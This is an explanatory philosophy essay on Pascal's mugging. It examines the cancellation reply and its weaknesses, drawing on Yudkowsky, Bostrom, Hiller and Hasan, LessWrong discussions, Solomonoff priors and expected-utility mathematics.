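# The cancellation reply to Pascal's mugging and its limits

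## What is Pascal's mugging, and why is it harder than Pascal's wager?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger promises an enormous benefit, or threatens an enormous harm, and asks for a small payment. He is almost certainly lying, but if the stake is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is not leads the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty to recommend paying. Most people who hear the story think paying would be foolish, but philosophers disagree about which part of the reasoning is wrong. According to one answer, the cancellation reply, the victim has overlooked the opposite possibility, that refusing brings the same benefit. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they offset each other, leaving only the cost of paying.

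Under the standard rule, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Paul Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, uses the example of a lottery with 100 tickets at $1 each and a prize of $1,000. A 1 in 100 chance of winning $1,000 is worth $10, so after subtracting the ticket price, buying a ticket has an expected value of $9. Not playing has an expected value of zero, so the rule recommends buying even though 99 in 100 buyers will lose their dollar. Philosophers often call this quantity "expected utility", where "utility" is a number for how much the agent values an outcome.

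### Five dollars against 3^^^^3 lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, named the problem in his 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it.

The carets stand for computer scientist Donald Knuth's up-arrows. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 levels high, and it has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. A fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation.

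Although 3^^^^3 is enormous, a short program can specify it, and Yudkowsky was thinking of agents that judge plausibility by the length of programs. The Solomonoff prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses in this way before any evidence comes in. A hypothesis whose shortest program is k bits long gets a weight of roughly 1 in 2^k, so each extra bit halves the weight. Magic powers from outside the Matrix get a low weight, since the program has to specify a simulated world, an operator outside it and a line of communication between that operator and the man who wants five dollars. But the prior depends only on the program's length, so the weight doesn't fall any further if the program runs for a long time or simulates a huge number of people.

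Suppose one more arrow in the threat takes ten more bits to describe. Adding it makes the threat about a thousand times less probable, but raises the number of victims from 3^^3, about 7.6 trillion, to 3^^^3, a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion 3s. The next arrow makes the mismatch worse. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a fraction written as a decimal point, enough zeros to fill a book as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still gives pretty much 3^^^^3.

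No real agent could run the Solomonoff prior itself. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that the prior is not computable and that the probabilities it assigns depend on which universal machine is used to measure the programs. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that ran and acted on a bounded version of it. A person would dismiss the mugger, but the AI would have no instinct to do so unless somebody had built one in. Slight differences among tiny probabilities of 3^^^^3 deaths would determine its actions, and the fate of the actual Earth would count for almost nothing. Yudkowsky considered lowering the probability of hypotheses that need a great deal of computation, but the same penalty would favour the idea that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which takes less space to compute than real galaxies. He ended the post without a solution.

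### A wallet worth one happy day

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue, removed the programs and the threat. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to come back tomorrow with double the contents of Pascal's wallet, or ten times, if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines but grants that there may be one chance in 1,000 that the man keeps his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that he would put the chance of receiving 20,000 livres much lower than the chance of receiving 100, because he doubts that the man has that much money.

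The mugger therefore claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension that let him supply any finite amount of utility. Before he names the reward, he gets Pascal to name a probability. Pascal assigns a probability of one in a quadrillion to the powers existing, and one in 10 quadrillion to the mugger both having them and using them to deliver on any promise he makes.

The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 util. At the probability Pascal has assigned to the mugger keeping his word, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected value of exactly 1 util, making the trade fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 100 utils, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

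Pascal makes the mugger's task easier by what he admits about his values. His utility function is unbounded, and twice as many happy days are always twice as good. He has no aversion to risk, so he values a remote chance of a huge prize at its probability times its value. He also doesn't discount the future. The mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion days would last more than two quadrillion years, and even a tiny annual discount would reduce the value of nearly all of them to almost nothing. The mugger remarks that he could manage without Pascal's views on risk and time. He does need the unbounded utility, because if value had a ceiling, a low enough credence would justify refusing any promise, however large.

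The change from a threat to a gift also rules out one reply. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that an agent can dispose of threats by committing in advance to ignore blackmail. That commitment doesn't help Bostrom's Pascal, because he isn't being blackmailed.

### The wager and its many gods

The historical Pascal had made a bargain of this shape himself. In the *Pensées*, the notes he left unfinished, he argued that one should believe in God out of self-interest, whatever the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the payoffs as follows, where f1, f2 and f3 are any finite values:

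| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

If the probability of God's existence is p, wagering for God has an expected value of ∞ × p + f1 × (1 − p). This is infinite for any p above zero, while wagering against God has a finite expected value.

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that its decision table leaves out other possible gods. Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason just as well in this way. In 1966 James Cargile showed how easy it is to multiply gods by imagining, for each real number x, a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. Ian Hacking's 1972 analysis, another standard reference, accepted the wager's reasoning as valid but found fault with its premises. Some imagined gods reverse Pascal's incentives, such as Michael Martin's "perverse master", mentioned in the Stanford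 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. If such a god has any positive probability, refusing to wager also has an infinite expected reward. This many-gods objection is the model for the fullest version of the cancellation reply, the many-muggers reply in Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023). According to Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, philosophers commonly regard the many-gods objection as decisive against the wager, though Duncan himself disputes its ambitious form.

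Defenders of the wager answer that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger proposed that when several options all have infinite expected value, one should back the most probable. He needed this as an extra principle, because infinity multiplied by one in ten and infinity multiplied by one in a trillion are the same infinity. Yudkowsky had the same feature in mind when he called the original wager "easily dealt with". Infinities are "featureless and blank", all the same size, and so it is easy to argue that they cancel. (Strictly speaking, equal infinities leave a tie, and an infinite reward minus an infinite punishment has no defined value. The wager loses its force either way.)

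Finite payoffs cancel less easily than infinite ones. Suppose Pascal thinks that refusing the mugger might also bring him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, with a probability of one in 11 quadrillion. Refusing is then worth about 91 utils and paying is worth 99, so he should still pay. The difference in probability affects the expected values without any extra principle. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, a vastly smaller difference would be enough to prevent cancellation, which is why Yudkowsky did not trust the possibilities to cancel.

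Another objection to the wager fails against the mugger for the same reason, which is that his offer is finite. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected value, because half of infinity is still infinity. The wager's premises therefore do not single out wagering for God as the best act. But if paying the mugger has an expected value of 99 utils, tossing a coin to decide whether to pay has an expected value of only 49.5, so Pascal does better to pay. When Bostrom's Pascal admits doubts about the mathematics of infinity, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

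### Rival replies

The simplest way to avoid the mugging is to limit how much any outcome can be worth. An agent for whom no outcome is worth more than 20 billion utils will refuse to give up 1 util whenever its credence is below one in 20 billion, whatever the mugger offers. Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, gave a mathematical argument for such a limit in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). He considered an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis compatible with what it has observed, and proved that if its utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if that function is bounded. The problem therefore arises even without a mugger. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), he suggested that a bounded utility function may be the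 simplest remedy. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists had reached the same conclusion from other gambles with infinite expected value, while others kept unbounded utilities and gave up assigning such gambles a number. A bound can also lead to strange behavior. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the website gwern.net, describes an immortal agent that reaches its maximum utility after a million years or so and then starves, because every possible action has become equally worthless. A bound high enough to prevent this would make the agent vulnerable to mugging again.

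A different proposal is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The same essay describes a game that exploits this rule. Set the threshold at one in 20 and roll a twenty-sided die with a friend who follows the rule. He wins a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and owes you a ruinous sum on 20. Because he treats the chance of a 20 as zero, he thinks he cannot lose and plays until it comes up. If the threshold is lower, the game works with a die that has more sides. Another problem is that any likely event can be divided into unlikely ones, each of which the rule would ignore. Hiller and Hasan's mugger might knock Pascal out at any of countless instants, each with a negligible chance, and Pascal is still right to step back.

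In *Counting on numbers*, a reply to the dialogue in the same issue of *Analysis*, Peter Baumann (2009) compares Pascal's position to a game in which two people each name a number and the higher one wins. Few would agree to go first. Pascal should likewise hear the promise before he names a probability, and his credence should fall as the promise grows, as it did when the talk was of 20,000 livres. However, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that paying a larger sum of money takes a larger fortune, whereas one magical power could deliver any amount. Pascal doubts that the mugger has the power, and a bigger promise need not add much to that doubt. A commenter on the post objected that the size of the promise is new information, which seems right. But for the reply to work, Pascal's credence has to fall at least as fast as the promise rises, and it is hard to see what would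 guarantee that.

Hiller and Hasan show how an attempt to keep the expected reward small can fail. In their example, Pascal gives a promise of x days of bliss a probability of 1 in 10^6 × (x + 1,000), which keeps the expected reward below a millionth of a day however large x becomes. The mugger then announces that whenever he promises x days, 2^x colleagues silently promise the same. The expected reward, summed over the promises he might make, now grows without limit. Pascal can make the total tiny again by replacing x with 2^x in his formula, but he admits that his only reason for doing so is that he wants to keep his wallet.

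The economist Robin Hanson argued that hardly anyone can be in a position to affect vast numbers of other people, which is a less arbitrary reason for credence to shrink as the mugger's number grows. In the Effective Altruism Forum's version of this argument, *Pascal's mugging*, the chance that someone has the power to affect 10^n people is roughly 1 in 10^n, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his number. Yudkowsky objects in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that an agent with so low a starting credence would apparently have to keep disbelieving the mugger even after he snapped his fingers and made a giant silhouette appear.

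The cancellation reply requires none of these changes. Utility can be unbounded, tiny probabilities count in full, and Pascal can keep his probability of one in 10 quadrillion whatever the mugger promises. The reply claims that if Pascal counts the vast rewards that might follow from refusing as well as those that might follow from paying, the two totals are equal. Hiller and Hasan can therefore present it as a defence of classical decision theory. But because it keeps utility unbounded, the reply is vulnerable to de Blanc's theorem, since an agent whose expected utilities are all undefined has no totals to compare.

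## How is the cancellation supposed to work?

The cancellation reply depends on a probability that the mugger never asks about. Let V be the value of the vast reward and c the cost of paying. Let a be the probability that Pascal gets the reward if he pays, and b the probability that he gets it if he refuses. Paying is then worth aV − c and refusing is worth bV. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the advantage of paying:

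(a − b)V − c

Pascal should pay if this is above zero and keep his wallet if it is below.

In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger gets Pascal to name a, the probability that he will get the promised happy days if he pays, but neither of them mentions b, the probability that he will get them if he refuses. With a at one in 10 quadrillion and V at 1,000 quadrillion happy days, aV is 100 utils, which leaves 99 after the loss of the wallet. Paying gains Pascal all 99 only if b is zero. If b is also one in 10 quadrillion, refusing is worth 100 utils and paying is worth 99, so paying leaves him one happy day worse off. The mugger can't change this by promising more, because as long as a and b are equal, (a − b)V is zero however large V is.

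On this accounting, Pascal's chance of a reward from the Seventh Dimension is still worth 100 utils. He only has to think that handing over his wallet has no effect on that chance, not that the chance is negligible.

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens a harm instead. V becomes the badness of 3^^^^3 deaths, and what counts is how far paying lowers their probability. In place of a − b, the formula has the probability of the deaths if the victim refuses minus their probability if he pays. (This is the same a − b as before if the "payoff" is that the people are spared.)

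Cancellation depends on the difference between the probability that the people die if the victim refuses and the probability that they die if the victim pays. A mugger with real powers who would kill them either way adds equally to both probabilities, and one who would spare them either way adds to neither, so these cases don't affect the difference. The remaining possibilities are that the mugger kills only if the victim refuses, as threatened, and that he kills only if the victim pays, which is the mirror hypothesis. These two cancel only if they are equally probable, so it isn't enough for the victim to suspect that the mugger is lying.

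### Three comments from 2007

The reply first appeared in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*. Some archived copies omit the commenters' names, but replies in the thread identify Tom McCabe as the one who asked why refusing the mugger should make the deaths more likely rather than less. McCabe imagined that our world might be a simulation with eccentric programmers, in which typing the letters QWERTYUIOP causes almost infinite suffering in the world outside. People type them anyway, and McCabe thought they were right to, because typing them might just as easily save lives.

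A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Andrew argued that anyone who takes such enormous stakes seriously must also consider having "got the sign wrong", so that paying kills the people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI calculating the two probabilities could not be relied on to find them exactly equal. Andrew replied that exact cancellation wasn't the issue, and objected that Yudkowsky had made up all the numbers and then insisted that the difference between them favour paying. This claim is weaker than exact cancellation (a = b), since it says only that a − b might be negative. Yudkowsky thought an AI that found a negative difference would behave just as unreasonably, because it would refuse the mugger but the 3^^^^3 lives would still outweigh everything else it cared about.

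Another commenter, whom the others call Michael, argued that the two hypotheses are equally probable because the reversed one is exactly as complex as the original and has the same evidence behind it. In terms of the Solomonoff prior, the original hypothesis is a program for a world whose operator kills the people if the victim refuses, and the reversed hypothesis changes "refuses" to "pays". If the new program is no longer than the old one, the two hypotheses start with equal weights. If everything the victim has observed is equally likely under both, the weights stay equal after updating by Bayes' theorem. Michael still thought the problem worth attention, partly because it divided so many people who normally agreed with one another.

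### Other people in the alley

Hiller and Hasan develop the reply by continuing Bostrom's dialogue from the point where the mugger claims magical powers. Their Pascal first looks for a probability for the mugger's promise that will let him keep his wallet. If he sets a floor below which the probability never falls, he is in the same position as Bostrom's Pascal. A probability that falls in proportion to the size of the promise fails because of the mugger's silent colleagues, and Pascal would have to revise one that falls faster each time the mugger added to his story. He could also decline to assign the promise a probability, but then he would have to explain why he assigns probabilities to anything else.

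Pascal thinks he recognises the trick from the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing puzzle that has long troubled expected value theory. A player whose coin lands heads n times before the first tails wins 2^n roubles. The probability of n heads followed by tails is 1/2^(n+1), so each possible n adds half a rouble to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. Pascal paid a million roubles to play and won four. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game, arguing that anyone who offers it is pretending to have an unlimited bank. Hiller and Hasan consider the mugging a deeper problem because that answer doesn't work on the mugger, who needs only some chance of being able to deliver, not a coin or a bank. The mugger invites the reader to imagine that he is secretly the next person they will talk to.

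Pascal's attempts all concern what he might receive if he pays. A stranger joins the conversation and asks what Pascal might receive if he refuses. For example, one of the mugger's colleagues might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has been insisting that nothing metaphysically possible should get a probability of zero. The stranger then asks him for a probability distribution over all the other offers Pascal might receive after refusing, and the mugger protests that there are too many to think of.

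According to Hiller and Hasan, the mugging is persuasive because of what they call decision-theoretic salience. A possibility is salient in this sense if the agent has included it in the calculation, either individually or as part of a long series covered by a single probability distribution. The mugger gets Pascal to include a remote reward for paying by describing it. Pascal leaves out the equally remote rewards for refusing because nobody has described them. Even if he judges the mugger's promise correctly, he can still reach the wrong answer, because he has counted the remote possibilities on only one side of the choice.

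Pascal's first attempt to show that the two sides balance is too crude. He suggests that all stories that overturn the laws of nature have about the same tiny probability. The mugger objects that some of these stories are conjunctions of others, and a conjunction can't be more probable than its parts. The stranger accepts this and proposes pairing the outcomes. For every unlikely outcome of paying, there is an unlikely outcome of refusing with the same probability and the same reward, so Pascal can ignore both sets.

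The stranger gives the example of a wallet that grows wings and flies into a sink. If Pascal hands his wallet over, it might land in the mugger's sink, which is much less likely if he keeps it. But if he keeps it, it might land in his own sink, and as far as anyone can tell that is just as likely. So a strange event can be more likely after one choice than after the other and still cancel out, provided that a matching event is as likely after the other choice. The mugger replies that his sink is probably bigger. The stranger concedes that it may be, and falls back on the claim that the total expected value of all the unlikely outcomes is the same for both choices. The stranger admits that if it weren't, perhaps Pascal should take the offer.

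If every pair matched exactly, paying and refusing would give Pascal the same chance of every vast reward, and refusing would also let him keep his wallet. He could prefer refusing for that reason without calculating any totals. It wouldn't matter if the totals were infinite or undefined, as de Blanc proved they would be for certain agents with unbounded utility. Once some pairs fail to match, his choice depends on the totals, and de Blanc's theorem is a problem again.

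### Small risks with no mirror

Hiller and Hasan think Pascal may ignore an improbable outcome only if it is balanced by a counterpart on the other side of the choice, and many small risks aren't. When Pascal drives his car, the emissions have a slight chance of making the world worse and an even slighter chance of making it better. These chances don't fully cancel, and the remaining expected harm gives him a reason not to drive frivolously. He still drives to work because he hopes the benefits outweigh that harm, though he concedes that he may be a bit selfish.

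The mugger objects that a blow could fall at any of countless instants, and at each one it may be less likely than his keeping his promise. If Pascal disregards the promise, why should he worry about being hit? Pascal answers that moving away lowers his overall chance of being knocked out. The mugger replies that if each possibility is negligible by itself, it can't start to count because there are others like it. The stranger agrees with the mugger about this but gives a better answer than Pascal's by pointing out that moving away lowers the chance of a blow at every instant. Moving is safer at every instant, so no instant cancels another. Dividing the danger among a quadrillion instants makes the difference between staying and moving tiny at each one, but these differences still add up to the same total.

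The stranger contrasts the blow with possibilities that "grandly violate what we take to be the causal order of things". Pascal knows how standing near a violent man can get him hurt, but he knows of no mechanism by which handing over ten livres produces quadrillions of days of bliss. The St. Petersburg game is a less clear case. At the end of the dialogue, Pascal wonders whether cancellation might also resolve it. After fifty heads in a row he would suspect that he was mad or living in a faulty simulation, and perhaps from some point on he would be just as likely to get the reward however the coins fell. That seems a stretch, because the game has rules that connect heads with roubles, and the house had shown him stacks of cash before he played.

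### Is having no reason to favour either side enough?

The stranger concedes that some of the remote possibilities may be more likely than others "in some objective sense", but says that Pascal has no reason to give one side a greater total than the other. This concession doesn't weaken the argument, because an expected value calculation uses the agent's own probabilities, and an imbalance unknown to Pascal can't affect them. But having no reason to think that a is larger or smaller than b is different from having a reason to think that they are equal, and Hiller and Hasan need some way to infer the second from the first.

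The usual way to get the cancellation is to apply the principle of indifference, under which an agent gives two possibilities equal probability when the evidence supports neither over the other. Applied to a reward for paying and a reward for refusing, it makes a and b exactly equal. However, the principle is notorious for giving different answers when one divides up the possibilities differently, and it doesn't specify whether Pascal should count acts or people. Suppose he counts the people in the alley. The mugger might reward him for paying, while the Boss and one of the colleagues might each reward him for refusing. If he gives each of these three possibilities a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, b is twice a, and refusing is worth 200 utils against 99 for paying. If the colleague would reward him for paying instead, paying is worth 199 utils and refusing 100.

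In the thread under Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, one commenter asked how a computation "starting with zero data" could arrive at anything but a zero difference. A computation using the Solomonoff prior can, because the prior gives hypotheses unequal weights before any data arrive if their shortest programs differ in length. Michael's argument is therefore better than an appeal to ignorance. It doesn't depend on how Pascal divides up the possibilities, and it gives a positive reason for equality, that the two programs are the same length, though someone would have to show that they are.

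Pascal might try to do without the principle and rely only on having no reason to favour either side. Hiller and Hasan quote a modest claim of this kind from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who is not inclined to think that extremely unlikely deities, considered as a group, make his prospects "particularly better or worse" whichever way he acts. But this may not give Pascal a reason to keep his wallet. Suppose he can say only that b lies somewhere between half of a and one and a half times a. Refusing is then worth between 50 and 150 utils, and paying is worth 99. He has no reason to pay, but he has no reason to refuse either, because the single util in his wallet is too small to matter when the value of refusing is uncertain by 50 utils in either direction. If a and b were exactly equal, he would have a reason to refuse even if the wallet held only one livre.

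So the absence of a reason is enough to stop the mugger from claiming that Pascal is irrational if he refuses, but Hiller and Hasan need more, because they want classical decision theory to recommend keeping the wallet. That theory requires Pascal to assign a single number to b, and if the number is well below a, it recommends paying. The argument for setting b equal to a is most convincing in an example like McCabe's, where the two hypotheses differ only in which act brings the harm and nobody has offered evidence for either. It is less convincing in Pascal's case, because the mugger is telling him which act brings the reward.

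## How exact must the balance be, and can it be that exact?

The balance does not have to be exact for Pascal to do better by keeping his wallet. Refusing is better whenever (a − b)V is less than c, or a − b is less than c/V. With the figures from Bostrom's dialogue, a is 10^-16, V is 10^18 happy days and c is 1, so refusing is better as long as b falls short of a by less than 10^-18, which is 1% of a. If b is 0.5% smaller than a, accepting the offer brings Pascal an expected gain of half a util and a loss of one util.

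The mugger can narrow that margin by promising more. As a share of a, the margin is c/(aV), the price of the offer divided by its expected reward. If he promises 10^21 days and Pascal leaves a unchanged, b may fall short of a by only 0.001%. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, almost any residual (the difference a − b) determines whether Pascal should pay. In the thread under *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky gave the example of a residual of 2^(−googolplex), where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

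An error in the other direction lets Pascal keep his wallet but is just as awkward for the theory. If b is 2% larger than a and the promise stands at 10^21 days, refusing is worth about 2,000 utils more than paying. Pascal should then be willing to spend a thousand times what his wallet holds to make sure he doesn't hand it over. For the ten livres alone to determine his choice, the residual has to lie within c/V of zero on both sides.

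### The mugger's word

Suppose that a and b were equal until the mugger spoke. When Tom McCabe asked in 2007 why refusing should make the deaths more likely, one answer was "Because he said so", since people keep their word more often than chance would predict. By Bayes' theorem, the mugger's speech multiplies the ratio of a to b by the probability that he would say these words if he rewards payment, divided by the probability that he would say them if he rewards refusal. If he is only 2% likelier to say them in the first case, a ends up about 2% larger than b. A mugger who told the truth 51 times in 100 would produce a larger gap than this. With V at 10^18, even the 2% gap puts paying ahead by roughly one util.

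Other commenters tried to reduce that 2% to zero. One argument was that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so people's usual behavior may be no guide to his. The reply was that he would still be an agent, and that the link between what agents say and what they do should be weaker than it is for people, but not absent. Commenters also argued that he might be making the threat only to test the victim, and that he has opened the conversation with what looks like an outrageous lie for profit. These are good reasons to trust him very little, but they don't make the mirror hypothesis equally likely. As one commenter observed, there is no obvious reason to want to torture people only if the victim hands over the money.

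A record of honesty would upset the balance further. One commenter imagined a mugger who has threatened the same victim over minor things before. The victim sometimes paid and sometimes didn't, and the mugger kept his word every time. The evidence then plainly favours the mugger's hypothesis over its mirror.

An exact balance is more plausible in McCabe's keyboard example, because nobody has made any claim about QWERTYUIOP. One participant agreed that, as far as anyone knows, typing those letters is as likely to save the universe as to destroy it, but thought that the mugger's threat is "a shred of Bayesian evidence" and that a shred is enough to upset the balance. Someone else doubted even the keyboard example, because the operator of the simulation might have put that particular idea into McCabe's head.

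A commenter called Kindly, writing under the LessWrong post *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, questioned whether a few familiar sentences change anyone's probabilities much. The reply was that they needn't, because a change of one in a googolplex is decisive when 3^^^3 utils are at stake. Under the Solomonoff prior, it is also hard to see how the change could be that small. A hypothesis's weight falls to one in a googolplex only when its shortest program is about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long, and the known universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Kindly answered that such a change matters only if the probabilities were already balanced to within one in a googolplex. That is true, but the cancellation reply fails either way. If the balance was that fine, the mugger's words upset it, and if it wasn't, some other remote possibility was already determining what Pascal should do.

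### Would a being with such powers want a wallet?

In the dialogue by Hiller and Hasan, the mugger asks whether giving his word doesn't earn him some extra credence. The stranger eventually answers with Bayes' theorem. Let S be the hypothesis that the mugger has the powers he claims, and M the fact that he is in the alley trying to get Pascal's wallet. Then

P(S | M) = P(M | S) P(S) / [P(M | S) P(S) + P(M | not S) P(not S)]

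P(S) is tiny to begin with. P(M | S) is also much smaller than P(M | not S), because a being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would hardly bother with ten livres, while ordinary men often want money. The attempted mugging is therefore evidence that the mugger lacks the powers he claims. Hiller and Hasan conclude, against Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that the mugger's testimony should not raise Pascal's credence in what he says.

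They are probably right about the powers. But the residual also depends on what the mugger would do with them. If a and b both come from the mugger, and b is 10% smaller than a, the residual is 10^-17, which is worth 10 utils when V is 10^18. If the Bayesian argument then cuts Pascal's credence in the powers to a thousandth of what it was, the residual shrinks to 10^-20 and is worth a hundredth of a util, so Pascal keeps his wallet. But b is still 10% smaller than a, so the mugger only has to promise a thousand times as many days to make the residual worth 10 utils again. A commenter in the 2007 thread similarly argued that even if the chance that the mugger is telling the truth is as low as one in the square root of 3^^^3, the expected number of deaths is the square root of 3^^^3, which is still unimaginably large.

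The stranger himself argues something slightly different, that the chance of the mugger's story being true is no greater than the chance of Pascal getting his bliss by keeping the wallet. On this view the evidence lowers a, which depends on the mugger, but not b, which depends on the colleagues and on whatever else might happen to Pascal. That would justify refusing, but it wouldn't be cancellation, because if a is smaller than b, the remote rewards still decide the case, in favour of keeping the wallet. One of the colleagues, or some unseen admirer of generosity, might also reward Pascal for paying, and distrusting the mugger doesn't help Pascal compare those chances with the chance of a reward for refusing.

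The Bayesian answer does give a reason to move the 2% towards zero. If the being in the alley can't want the money, his motives are obscure, so what he says is weaker evidence of what he would do. But the argument doesn't show that the figure should be exactly zero.

### Down to the last decimal place

In 2007, Yudkowsky told Andrew that an AI could not count on exact equality and that evidence would make things worse. Once the AI observes anything that bears even faintly on a very large universe, he argued, the resulting difference in expected utility outweighs every other consideration.

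Yudkowsky returned to the point in a 2013 comment on Pentashagon's *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging* (2013). In that post, the mugger lets the victim pick a program and promises one unit of utility for every bit it writes before halting. The most that a halting program of a given length can write is a busy beaver number, and these numbers eventually outgrow any function a computer can calculate. Yudkowsky had just deleted a nearby comment, from someone he called a known troll, arguing that opposite hypotheses ought to cancel. He wrote that their consequences have no reason to cancel "exactly down to the Busy-Beaverth decimal place" unless someone adds this as an axiom. He thought the axiom would be false and would produce badly calibrated probabilities. The cancellation would also have to hold whatever evidence the agent encountered for the rest of its life.

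The requirement about evidence looks harder to meet than the one about decimal places. Two mirror hypotheses might start with exactly equal probabilities for some reason of principle, but every later observation multiplies the ratio of those probabilities by its own likelihood ratio. If Pascal gives a coin to a beggar and then has a pleasant afternoon, that is very slight evidence for a world that rewards giving. The balance would survive only if each such event were exactly as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, or if later events exactly undid its effect.

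### The same problem without a mugger

Yudkowsky's 2013 comment was a reply to Kindly, who had called the version without a mugger the scariest. In that version, a person can form the hypothesis that sending Kindly five dollars by PayPal will save 3^^^3 people from torture and get them candy instead, even if nobody has asserted it. A commenter named Mitchell had said in 2007 that "you can pascal-mug yourself" in this way. Yudkowsky called this the real core of the problem and was somewhat surprised that Bostrom had left it out. In the discussion under *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, someone illustrated it with cookie jars. The existence of monotheistic religion is weak evidence for a god who tortures people for eternity if they steal from the cookie jar. A well-meaning AI probably should not respond by destroying all cookie jars, because there is no reason to think that this hypothesis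 would outweigh all the others, but some hypothesis would.

Several replies no longer apply without a mugger. Paul Crowley noted under Yudkowsky's comment that removing the mugger rules out game-theoretic solutions, since an agent can't deter a threat that nobody is making. Hiller and Hasan's point about the wallet doesn't apply either. But there is also no testimony to upset the balance, which should help the cancellation reply. Hiller and Hasan's stranger tells the reader that people don't need to give a wallet to the next person they meet, because they are just as likely to get the bliss by going about their ordinary business.

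Michael's argument offers a reason for this equality, which is that reversing a hypothesis leaves its complexity unchanged. In a programming language with an "if–else" instruction, it is easy to see what he had in mind. Swapping the two branches turns a world that rewards paying into one that rewards refusing, without adding a single character. But a programmer might have written only "if he pays, reward him", and then the reverse needs an extra "not". Which of the two is shorter depends on the machine that runs them, and one extra bit halves the weight. With b at half of a, refusing is worth 50 utils and paying 99. Program lengths come in whole bits, so the shortest programs for the two hypotheses either have equal weights or differ by at least a factor of two, far more than the 1% that Pascal can tolerate. (The full prior adds up every program that produces the same world, including long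 ones, so smaller differences are possible too.)

The swap may also fit badly with the rest of the program. If the operator of a simulation resembles the people in it, a short program might make both value generosity, while the mirror program would have to make the operator an exception. So Michael's argument is strongest for an arbitrary act, such as typing QWERTYUIOP, and weaker for acts that people already reward or punish. One participant in the 2007 thread said that "any imperfection in the mirror" is enough to bring back the original wager.

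Yudkowsky preferred to change the prior. In *Pascal's Muggle* he saw no better candidate than one that combines a penalty for complexity with a "leverage penalty" like Hanson's, which grows with the number of people at stake. This would make the balance much less delicate. If a falls in proportion as V rises, aV stops growing and the margin c/(aV) stops shrinking. With aV fixed at 100 utils, Pascal could tolerate a 1% shortfall in b whatever the mugger promised. But the leverage penalty would then offset most of the promised value, and if it were large enough, aV would be less than the value of the wallet and Pascal wouldn't need b at all.

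### Sums that depend on the order of their terms

So far Pascal has compared one reward for paying with one reward for refusing. Hiller and Hasan's stranger asks him to compare two endless collections of possible rewards, which raises a difficulty even if the probabilities contain no small errors.

Suppose that for every positive whole number n there is a possible prize of 2^n happy days. The probability that Pascal gets it only if he pays is 1/2^(n+1), and so is the probability that he gets it only if he refuses. (These probabilities add up to 1 over all n.) Count a prize for paying as +2^n and a prize for refusing as −2^n. Each prize, multiplied by its probability, then contributes either +1/2 or −1/2. Ignoring the loss of the wallet, the expected advantage of paying is therefore the sum of infinitely many terms of +1/2 and infinitely many of −1/2.

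If Pascal pairs +2 with −2, +4 with −4 and so on, every pair comes to zero and so does the total. But he could set +2 aside and pair −2 with +4, −4 with +8 and so on. He still counts each prize exactly once and every pair comes to zero, but the total is now the one half contributed by +2. If he sets aside the first four prizes for paying and pairs −2 with +32, −4 with +64 and so on, the total is 2 utils, more than the wallet is worth. Setting aside prizes for refusing instead makes the total negative. If he takes two prizes for paying with each prize for refusing, the total grows without limit.

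Pairing prizes of the same size seems natural, and because all the chances match here, Pascal can prefer refusing without adding anything up. He can rely on stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer a given chance of a better payoff to the same chance of a worse one. But this argument needs the chances to match. If the mugger's word makes one of the large prizes for paying even slightly more probable, paying gives the better chance of a payoff at least that large, while refusing still gives the better chance of at least one util. Neither option then dominates, so Pascal has to go back to the totals, which depend on how he groups the terms.

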